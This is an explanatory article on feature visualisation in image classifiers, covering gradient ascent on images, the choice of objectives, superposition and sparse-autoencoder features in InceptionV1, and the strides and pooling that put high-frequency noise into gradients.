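# Feature visualisation, image parameterisation and the building blocks of interpretability for vision networks

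## What feature visualisation is

Feature visualisation is a method for making a picture of what one part of a trained neural network responds to. A program starts with an image of random noise, measures how strongly the chosen part responds, and changes the image slightly so that the response grows. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. With some precautions, the noise turns into something a person can recognise, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a row of eyes. The term covers both the method and the pictures, and an older name for the method is activation maximisation. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which are networks that give a photograph a score for each category in a fixed list.

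People want such pictures because nobody writes a classifier's rules by hand. Training sets millions of numbers, called weights, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a list of them about which visual patterns the network has learned to use.

### Layers, channels and neurons

An image classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the layer below produced. The standard example in this field is GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues presented in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It has 22 layers with weights, about 6.8 million weights in all, and sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition.

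GoogLeNet's input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Most of its layers are convolutional, which means that the layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image. One filter therefore yields a grid of numbers, high where its pattern is present and low or zero where it is absent. A layer has many filters, and their grids, laid on top of each other, form a three-dimensional array of height, width and channels. The numbers in this array are the layer's activations. As the image passes up through the network, the grids shrink and the channels multiply:

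| Stage of GoogLeNet | Height × width | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Module 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| Module 4a | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| Module 4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| Module 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |
| Class scores | 1 × 1 | 1,000 |

The later literature calls the modules mixed3a, mixed4d and so on. Each module runs filters of several sizes in parallel and stacks their outputs. For example, the 528 channels of mixed4d come from 112 filters of size 1×1, 288 of size 3×3, 64 of size 5×5 and 64 on a pooling branch, which summarises neighbouring values before filtering them.

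A channel is one feature detector applied at every position of a layer. In mixed4d, each channel is a 14 by 14 grid of activations. A neuron is one channel at one position, and mixed4d has 103,488 of them. A logit is the network's raw score for one class, before the softmax function turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) write a neuron as `layer_n[x,y,z]`, a channel as `layer_n[:,:,z]` and a logit as `pre_softmax[k]`, where the colons mean "all positions". A "unit" is whatever someone chooses to visualise, including a weighted combination of channels.

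Usage in the literature is looser than this. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method, uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert themselves caption a picture as the neuron "layer mixed4a, unit 11", which gives a layer and a channel but no position.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) write in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that they used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful to humans, and that they did not yet know why. Good pictures from GoogLeNet are therefore weak evidence about other networks.

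### Gradient ascent on an image

The method relies on the gradient of an activation with respect to the input image. The gradient is a list that gives, for each number in the image, the rate at which the activation changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. For GoogLeNet the list has 150,528 entries. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them in one backward pass through the layers. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image, whereas training adjusts the weights and leaves the images unchanged.

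Let $x_t$ be the image after $t$ steps, $a(x)$ the activation of the chosen unit on image $x$, and $\epsilon$ a small step size. The update rule is then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

and the whole procedure, called gradient ascent because it climbs towards higher activation, runs as follows:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
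3. Compute the gradient of that activation with respect to every pixel value.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Return to step 2, and stop once the activation passes a chosen threshold or the steps run out.

In the simplest case, a first-layer unit before rectification computes a weighted sum of pixel values, $a(x) = w \cdot x$. Its gradient is $w$ for every image, so each step adds $\epsilon w$ and the picture becomes an image of the filter. The activation also rises without limit as the contrast grows, so the image's magnitude must be constrained. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, rescaled the image after every step to the average overall magnitude of the training images.

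For units in deeper layers, the gradient changes with the image, and the activation as a function of the image can have many separate peaks. Gradient ascent finds a peak uphill from its starting point, but not necessarily the highest one. Erhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting from nine different random images for each unit. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, both for networks trained on 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits and for those trained on 12 by 12 patches of natural images. On 20 by 20 patches, different starts no longer led to the same pattern. The researchers suspected that the larger patches were too varied for one pattern to describe a unit. GoogLeNet's input has about 125 times as many pixels as a 20 by 20 patch.

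On a modern classifier, the rule alone mostly produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a viewer, so every practical version constrains the image in some way.

### Optimisation, dataset examples and attribution

A researcher can also study what a unit does without optimisation, by running a collection of real photographs through the network and keeping those that activate the unit most, often the top nine. These photographs, called dataset examples, are easy to read because they are ordinary images, and they can show variety. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert point out that a dataset also contains images that activate a unit moderately or hardly at all, while optimisation generally gives a single extreme case.

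Dataset examples also have drawbacks. If a unit's top image shows a bird on a branch, the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch, and one cannot tell which from the photograph alone. Nguyen and colleagues add that the dataset may not contain the most informative image, and that someone still has to work out what a large set of top images has in common. Erhan and colleagues had raised a similar concern ten years earlier, asking how many examples to keep and how to combine them.

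Attribution estimates how much each part of a particular image contributed to a given response. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the gradient of a class score at a real photograph and displayed its size at each pixel as a heat map, called a saliency map, which shows where the score is sensitive to changes in the photograph. Following the gradient for many steps from a blank or random image instead produces a picture of what raises the score in general.

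Attribution can therefore locate the region of a photograph that raised the "Labrador retriever" score. It does not show what the units involved respond to in other images. Optimisation and dataset examples address that question. Older papers blur the distinction, and some call attribution "feature visualization".

### The argument from causes

The main argument for preferring optimisation to dataset examples, given by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, is that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany those causes. Birds and branches appear together in photographs, so a unit that responds only to birds will have top images full of branches. An optimiser that starts from noise adds branch-like pixels only if they raise the activation, so a picture without branches suggests that the unit does not need them.

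"Cause" here means a cause of the network's response, which can differ from what a person would consider essential to the object. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, generated pictures for the class "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. On the causal reading, the method worked properly, because arms do raise the dumbbell score and the picture exposes a flaw in what the network learned. A set of top-scoring photographs would also have shown arms, but not whether the arms contributed to the score.

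Another weakness of the argument is that a pattern may drive a unit strongly and still be unlike anything that drives it in ordinary use. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, ran gradient ascent on a model that predicts brain-scan responses to images. Their optimised pictures for a face-selective region produced about four times the predicted response that a natural photograph of a face did. They interpret these pictures as exaggerated stimuli rather than typical examples of what the region responds to. The causal link also depends on the optimiser working without a learned model of realistic images, since such a model can add plausible scenery of its own. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues cite the absence of such a model as a reason to trust their pictures.

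Recent evidence supports the criticism of dataset examples more strongly than it supports using synthetic images instead. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They found directions that were active on nearly identical images and regions but represented different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. Their method strengthens or weakens one direction in the network's representation of a real image and decodes the result back into a picture, rather than optimising an image from noise.

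To measure whether the edited pictures help, the researchers gave a language model various kinds of evidence about a direction and had it predict which of two unseen photographs would activate that direction more. Guessing scores 50% on this task. For one network on a dataset of North American birds, accuracy was 66.3% with top images alone and 68.2% with edited pictures added. Across four datasets and two networks, adding the edits raised accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons, by between 0.4 and 2.8 percentage points. Both exceptions came from ImageNet. Adding ordinary photographs with *low* activation helped more, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, so part of the ambiguity comes from looking only at top images, and other photographs from the dataset can reduce it.

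Some researchers, including Geirhos and colleagues (2023) in *Don't trust your eyes*, doubt that pictures optimised from noise are reliable.

### A short history

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues searched for the preferred stimuli of units in deep networks, using gradient ascent to generate images instead of choosing them from an existing set. Their networks were small and trained without labels.

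In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues became, to their knowledge, the first to apply the method to ImageNet classifiers. They maximised a class score minus a penalty on large pixel values. In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google amplified whatever an entire layer detected in a photograph, which filled clouds with birds and hybrid animals. Their released code, DeepDream, started a small art movement.

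In November 2017, *Feature Visualization* shifted the focus from whole layers to individual channels, with pictures of every channel in GoogLeNet. A companion post from Google Research, also called *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, patterns, parts and objects. In a blog post called *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote that the original article had not connected these detectors to the network's decisions. The Distill article of the same name made that connection in March 2018 by combining the pictures with attribution, and Google released Lucid, a code library for making the pictures. In July, *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) showed that, instead of changing pixels directly, the optimiser can change any set of numbers that a differentiable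 process turns into an image, including the texture of a 3D object.

Researchers still use the basic loop on newer targets. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied it to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The resulting pictures were more diffuse than those from convolutional networks. *SALVE* (2025) extends the loop to the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns.

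## Choosing what to visualise and what to maximise

Gradient ascent can raise any number that a network computes from an image, as long as the number changes smoothly with the pixels. Whoever makes the picture chooses this number, called the objective, and different choices give very different pictures of the same network.

### The standard objectives

Let $A_{h,w,c}(x)$ be the activation of channel $c$ at row $h$ and column $w$ of some layer when the input image is $x$, and let $s_k(x)$ be the logit of class $k$. *Feature Visualization* lists five objectives, which come to the following in this notation:

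| Target | Number to maximise |
|---|---|
| Neuron | $A_{h,w,c}(x)$ |
| Channel | $\sum_{h,w} A_{h,w,c}(x)$ |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{h,w,c} A_{h,w,c}(x)^2$ |
| Class logit | $s_k(x)$ |
| Class probability | $e^{s_k(x)} \big/ \sum_j e^{s_j(x)}$ |

A neuron responds only to the patch of the image that its filters can reach. Pixels outside the patch have a gradient of zero, so the optimiser never changes them. The channel objective adds up one detector's activations over every position (196 in mixed4d). Because of this sum, its pictures tend to fill with repeats of one pattern, so a picture covered in eyes does not mean that the detector prefers many eyes to one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used this objective for most of the pictures in their article.

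The layer objective squares the activations, so its gradient is $\sum 2A_{h,w,c}\,\partial A_{h,w,c}/\partial x$, which gives an activation of 4 four times the weight of an activation of 1. Whatever the layer already detects most strongly therefore grows fastest, which is why DeepDream turned vaguely bird-like clouds into birds. The result depends heavily on the starting image, and we learn little from it about any particular unit.

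An image can also be optimised so that its activations in a layer match those of a given photograph as closely as possible. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call this code inversion and distinguish it from activation maximisation because it reveals which information about one photograph a layer retains.

### Logits and probabilities

To visualise a class, the probability looks like the natural choice, since it is the classifier's final output. The trouble is that it depends on every logit at once. Take a classifier with two classes whose logits are both 0, so that each class has a probability of 0.5. Raising the target's logit to 1 gives the target a probability of

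$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0}} \approx 0.73,$$

and leaving the target at 0 while lowering its rival to −1 gives

$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73.$$

The first change adds evidence for the target, and the second only removes evidence for the rival. The target's probability can rise while the evidence for it falls. For example, the probability is 0.95 with the target at −2 and the rival at −5.

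The same thing happens with 1,000 classes. The logarithm of the target's probability $p_k$ has its peaks in the same places as the probability itself, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x} = (1-p_k)\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x} \;-\; \sum_{j\neq k} p_j\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x}.$$

The weights $p_j$ on the rival classes add up to $1-p_k$, which is the weight on the target. At every step, the optimiser therefore puts as much weight on lowering the rivals' scores as on raising the target's. A picture made this way for "Labrador retriever" may contain patterns that serve only to lower the scores of other dogs.

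Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that, in their experience, logits give better-looking pictures. They describe the explanation above as the standard one, but add a rival explanation that softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. The gradient of the raw probability is the expression above multiplied by $p_k$. If 1,000 classes start out level, $p_k$ is 0.001, and the gradient is a thousandth of the size it has for the logarithm. Researchers who construct adversarial examples (images altered to fool a classifier) had sometimes avoided this difficulty with an equivalent objective based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials. *Feature Visualization* reports that this trick seemed no better than raw probabilities. This is evidence against the rival explanation, since fixing the small gradient should have improved the pictures, but it is weak evidence because the comparison was an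 impression rather than a measurement.

Maximising a logit also has a drawback, because the objective does not penalise high logits for other classes. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the "grocery store" logit from various starting images, the network labelled one of the results most confidently as "custard apple" and another as "fig", with "grocery store" second. The confusion was informative because it reflected what the network had learned from its training photographs of grocery stores, many of which are close-ups of produce.

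### Directions in activation space

The 528 activations at one position of mixed4d are the coordinates of a point in a space with 528 dimensions, called activation space, in which each channel is one axis. Any other direction in the space is a weighted combination of channels. With weights $v_c$, the objective becomes

$$\sum_{h,w}\sum_c v_c\,A_{h,w,c}(x).$$

A channel is a direction with one weight set to 1 and the rest to 0. The gradient of a weighted sum of channels is the same weighted sum of their gradients. One backward pass computes it, so visualising a direction takes no more computation than visualising a channel.

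The simplest way to combine two units is to maximise their sum. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit, and the optimiser produced a black and white mosaic. They also moved gradually from one channel to another by maximising $(1-t)$ times the first plus $t$ times the second for increasing $t$. Keeping the objects in the same place from frame to frame requires further constraints on the image.

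Such pictures show how two detectors can share an image, but maximising the sum of their activations does not require both patterns to appear, because activations of 10 and 0 score the same as 5 and 5. If only one pattern appears, the other detector's activation may just have been harder to raise.

### Single channels against random directions

A channel is only one direction among infinitely many, so it is not obvious why anyone should look at channels first. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether units differ from random directions, using photographs rather than optimised images. They compared the held-out images with the highest $\langle\phi(x), e_i\rangle$ to those with the highest $\langle\phi(x), v\rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is a layer's activation vector, $e_i$ the axis of unit $i$ and $v$ a random direction. In both networks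 trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier, the images for a random direction appeared to the eye to have as much in common as the images for a unit, and the researchers concluded that nothing distinguished units from random directions.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, counted the concepts that channels detect instead of judging the channels by eye. They assembled a dataset with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours to whole scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each channel, they compared the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% with the regions labelled as each concept. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A channel with a score above 0.04 counts as a detector for the concept, and a layer's total is the number of different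 concepts for which it has a detector. The threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it with an overlap of 8%, but the researchers report that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged.

They then took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places and applied a random rotation to activation space, so that each new channel was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer concept detectors. Partial rotations had smaller effects, which grew with the size of the rotation. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. When they retrained the upper layers of a similar network, its accuracy was 51.9% on the original activations and 51.7% on the rotated ones. The network therefore classified places about equally well with either set of axes, but the original channels matched human concepts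 much more often.

An observation in the same work partly explains the disagreement. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a mixed direction looked highly consistent, but the direction scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single channel. Szegedy and colleagues had looked only at top images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, working with GoogLeNet, took a position between the two. Random directions often seemed meaningful to them, but less often than channels did. They hand-picked the random directions shown in their article for being interpretable.

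The rotation experiment does not count channels that detect something outside its list of labels. More importantly, it shows only that channels beat random mixtures, not that they are the best possible set of directions. Zhou and colleagues expected some concepts to lie along combinations of several channels. The advantage of channels also varies with training. A version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training, had clearly fewer detectors, although it classified slightly better. The researchers suspect that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes more freely as it learns.

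### Polysemantic units and superposition

Some channels are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made several different pictures of unit 55 in GoogLeNet's mixed4e, they got cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. They took such cases as a sign that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

A polysemantic unit responds to different concepts, whereas a bell pepper unit that responds to red and green peppers detects one concept with two appearances. The two can be hard to distinguish. Nguyen and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet's sixth layer whose visualisation seemed to blend a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most included both, along with whales and sharks, so the unit might respond to "something underwater". Even with two attribution methods, the researchers could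 not determine whether the unit was a true mixture or their visualisation method had failed to separate the parts.

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A team at Anthropic studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, the network had to represent five features with two numbers. It kept only the two most important features when the features were often active, but stored more when each was rarely active, which caused some interference between them.

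An illustration in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) has three colours stored in two dimensions, and a few numbers show why this produces polysemantic neurons. Suppose that the colours lie 120 degrees apart:

| Colour | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Green | −1 | 0 |
| Blue | 0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds equally to red and to blue, so an optimiser that maximises it can use both, much as unit 55 yields cats and cars. Maximising the red *direction*, which weights the neurons by 0.5 and 0.87, avoids this mixture. Pure red then scores 1, while pure green and pure blue each score −0.5, which a rectifier sets to zero. If red and green are present together, each scores only 0.5 along its own direction. This interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

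A space with 528 dimensions has at most 528 directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. A layer could therefore hold many more features than it has channels. Some features may also not be single directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* points to recent findings of interpretable features with a more complicated geometry, and no single weighted sum is the right thing to maximise for those.

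### Finding directions worth visualising

Superposition explains why one might prefer directions to channels, but not how to choose the directions. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert admitted that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful ones.

One way to choose a direction to visualise is to start from a label. A researcher collects images with and without, say, a horse, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations, and uses the classifier's weights as the "horse" direction. Much of what this direction picks up may be the pasture rather than the horse. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained such classifiers for 148 kinds of object on the network ResNet50. They then trained a second set whose positive examples were all false positives from the first, such as images without horses that the first classifier had labelled "horse". The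 second set still recognised the original objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first set and 50% for guessing. The two directions for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". The researchers therefore recommend visualising labelled directions, and note that people rarely do so because they think they already know what the directions mean.

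Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They approximate each activation vector $a$ as

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are directions from a learned set, usually several times larger than the number of channels, $b$ is a constant vector, and the strengths $f_i(a)$ are zero or close to zero for most $i$ on any one input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. If features really are sparse and overlapping, this is a sensible way to look for them.

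Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came to vision from work on language models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) used them on vision models, as did Gu and colleagues in the experiments with edited photographs. By 2025 and 2026 SAE features had become a common target, though some studies chose other targets. Bladon and Bent, for example, maximised the predicted response of a brain region.

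*SALVE* gives a complete objective for one SAE feature. Its main network is ResNet-18, which condenses an image into 512 numbers $h(x)$ just before the final classification. The encoder, the half of the autoencoder that computes the strengths, turns these into features, and feature $l$ has the value $\phi_l(x) = w_l \cdot h(x) + b_l$. The optimiser maximises

$$\phi_l(x) \;-\; \lambda_{L2}\,\lVert x\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \lambda_{TV}\,\mathrm{TV}(x),$$

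in which the second term penalises large pixel values and the third penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The loop is the usual one, except that the gradient passes back through the encoder as well as the network. For a feature associated with golf balls, the noise first formed circles and then surfaces with a golf ball's dimples.

This is a fairly easy test, because the network sorted images into only ten classes and most classes had one dominant feature, so a picture of the golf-ball logit might well have looked similar. The formula also leaves the choice of sign implicit. Features in *SALVE* can be negative, and one that marks its class with a strongly negative value would have to be minimised instead. Many other autoencoders set all but the strongest features to exactly zero. An inactive feature then has no gradient, so the objective has to be its value before the cut-off.

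### What sparse autoencoders recovered in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of GoogLeNet. The network's curve detectors are probably its best-studied neurons. Each responds to curves in a particular orientation, but earlier researchers had found orientations for which no neuron seemed responsible. Gorton tested the SAE features on artificial curves with many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves in the missing orientations. The network had been detecting those curves with combinations of channels, which researchers could not find by examining channels one at a time.

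The autoencoders also split some mixed units into separate features. Channel 44 of the second convolutional layer, which earlier researchers could not categorise, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine stripes. Channel 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a detector for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries in the same orientation.

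Channel 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and a third feature that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on active features. The double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the features available to visualise depend on the penalty the researcher chooses.

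Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic count. In mixed3a and mixed3b, the main experiments covered only one of the parallel branches of filters, and later checks showed that many features spread across branches. Gorton also found that the copy of InceptionV1 in Lucent, a code library for feature visualisation, differed from the original in its normalisation layers, enough to change the network's behaviour significantly, which matters when comparing pictures between studies.

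Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, moved up to layers mixed4a through mixed4e, which include the cat, fox and car unit. These autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero. The features included animals facing left, animals facing right, animals near the bottom of the picture and particular kinds of dog. Their optimised pictures were often too abstract to read without photographs alongside, although the pictures and photographs usually agreed. Maximising a less mixed feature evidently does not guarantee a clearer picture, and controlled ratings are needed to establish whether people find SAE features easier to understand than channels.

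### Several pictures of one unit

Even with a good target, a single image may show only one of the things that increase the target's value. Running the optimiser again from different noise often produces much the same image, as Erhan and colleagues found in 2009, so it may not reveal the others.

*Feature Visualization* instead optimises several images together and rewards them for being different. To compare two images, it borrows a summary of texture from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. The summary is the Gram matrix $G$, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

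$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{h,w} A_{h,w,i}\,A_{h,w,j}.$$

Writing each image's matrix as one long list of numbers, $\mathrm{vec}(G_a)$ for image $a$, the diversity term is minus the cosine similarity, added up over all pairs:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_a \sum_{b\neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}.$$

Take a layer with two channels and two positions. In the first image, channel 1 has activations (2, 0) and channel 2 has (0, 1). The diagonal of the Gram matrix is 4 and 1, and the other entries are 0 because the channels are never active in the same place. In the second image the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 2), which gives a diagonal of 1 and 4. The cosine similarity is

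$$\frac{4\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 4}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{17}} = \frac{8}{17} \approx 0.47.$$

The sum counts the pair in both orders, so the diversity term is −16/17, or about −0.94. Two identical images would score −2, and two images that used entirely different channels would score 0. The optimiser maximises the unit's activation in every image together with this term, multiplied by some weight. Because the Gram matrix sums over positions, moving the same pattern to another corner barely raises the term, so the images have to differ in texture or content.

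Optimising a diverse set of pictures can correct a wrong reading of a unit. A single optimised picture of unit 143 in mixed4a contains two eyes and downward curves, and looks like the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse pictures have no eyes and one has upward curves, which suggests that the unit mainly responds to fur. The photographs that activate it are broadly consistent with this, and one shows a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. For unit 9 in mixed5a, the same procedure produced several kinds of ball.

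The diversity term can also add things to a picture that are not needed to activate the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn in particular about unrelated eyes. An eye that appears in one picture out of four, and in none of the photographs that activate the unit, more likely comes from the diversity term than from the unit. Another sign of trouble is variation that does not follow natural categories. In the ball pictures, for example, footballs do not separate cleanly from golf balls and tennis balls. Lowering the weight on the diversity term is a reasonable check, because a pattern that the unit responds to strongly should still appear.

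Nguyen and colleagues had taken the variety from real photographs. For a class, their method runs as follows:

1. Record AlexNet's seventh-layer activations for the roughly 1,300 training images of the class.
2. Compress each record to two numbers, so that similar images lie close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster.
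5. Run gradient ascent on the class logit from each blurry average instead of from noise.

For "bell pepper", the method produced images of a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", it produced rows of seats as well as the façade by day and by night. For units inside the network, the method clustered the 1,000 validation images or image patches that activated the unit most. Units in the first two layers showed no noticeable variety, but variety increased from the third layer upwards.

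Starting from photographs weakens the argument from causes, because a blue background in the result may be left over from the average rather than something the unit responds to. The optimiser does redraw much of the image. It often discarded the outlines in the average and kept only the colours and general layout, and from a blend of two photographs it usually produced one type or the other rather than a hybrid. But this also means that the starting image does not fully control the result. From photographs of stuffed or cut-open peppers, the optimiser drew whole ones. For one hidden unit, it produced a yellow dog whether it started from a white photocopier or a truck. The unit may have only one preferred pattern, or one pattern may be so much easier to reach that the optimiser misses the others.

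## Why plain optimisation gives noise, and how to suppress it

Plain gradient ascent on a modern classifier produces fine, high-contrast speckle. *Feature Visualization* reports that carefully tuning the step size does not prevent this. Long runs bring out some of what the unit detects, but the noise still dominates the picture. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) notes that the image also lacks a consistent overall structure.

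Researchers call this speckle high-frequency noise. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness and colour. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and make up its broad shapes, while high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next and make up its noise, fine textures and sharp edges. The noise is hard to suppress mainly because it shares these high frequencies with the textures and edges.

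### Checkerboards in the gradient

One cause of the noise is strided convolution, which networks use to shrink their grids. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two pixels at a time, which is how GoogLeNet's first layer turns 224 positions into 112. On the backward pass, the layer spreads each gradient value over the pixels that the filter covered, and some pixels receive more contributions than others. In one dimension, a filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2 covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 receive two contributions each, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 receive one. In two dimensions the imbalances multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions and others only one. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) identified this uneven overlap as a source of checkerboard patterns in both gradients and the images that networks generate.

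The problem can occur even when the filter covers every pixel the same number of times. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2×2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2, which covers each pixel exactly once. The gradient of the summed output is then 1 at three of every four pixels and −1 at the fourth, in a regular grid. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would meet all four weights and receive the same gradient, 2. The extreme case is a 1×1 filter with a stride of 2, which ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that these layers pass a gradient to only a quarter of their input positions.

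Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, sends the whole gradient to the position of that value and none to its neighbours. The position varies from window to window, so the resulting gradient pattern is less regular than a checkerboard. Odena and colleagues saw a disorganised pattern like this alongside the checkerboards and believed that max pooling caused it.

In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought strides and pooling were an important part of the explanation, but wrote that they did not fully understand the noise. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues ran the most thorough later test in *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), measuring how much high-frequency content the gradient of ResNet50 gains at each layer on the way back to the image. The content jumped at the pooling steps and stayed roughly level between them. An untrained ResNet50 showed much the same profile,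 so the pattern comes from the architecture, not from training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling, which shares the gradient equally within each window, reduced the high frequencies clearly but not completely. VGG16, an older convolutional network, showed similar jumps. There, max pooling with a stride of 1 added less noise than with a stride of 2, while a stride of 4 was no worse than 2.

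Herdt and colleagues instead replaced all but the first strided convolution with a smooth resizing step between two ordinary convolutions. They trained each replacement to imitate the original layer. This removed most of the checkerboard and made the gradients smoother, while ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%.

These experiments establish that strides and pooling put high-frequency patterns into gradients. However, both studies measured gradients at photographs, for use in attribution, and neither measured how much of the noise in a finished feature visualisation comes from strides and pooling. The most direct evidence on this comes from Odena and colleagues, who found that DeepDream produced severe artefacts when the image's position in the network's input stayed fixed, and milder ones when it changed at each step. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026)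 still describes pooling only as the likely reason that gradient-based attribution performs poorly on convolutional networks.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, propose a more general cause. The derivative of $\sin(\omega t)$ is $\omega\cos(\omega t)$, so taking a gradient amplifies oscillations in a function in proportion to their frequency. Averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input damps the rapid oscillations. "Frequency" here means how quickly the network's output varies as one pixel's value changes, not how quickly brightness varies across the image. The argument may help explain why gradients look noisy, but it does not predict a checkerboard.

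### The kinship with adversarial examples

The checkerboard appears even in a correctly computed gradient, because the network is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours. An optimiser that exploits this difference does raise the activation. Adversarial examples rely on the same kind of sensitivity. Odena and colleagues suggested that uneven gradients might make networks easier to fool, because small changes to a few sensitive pixels could have disproportionately large effects, but they did not test the idea.

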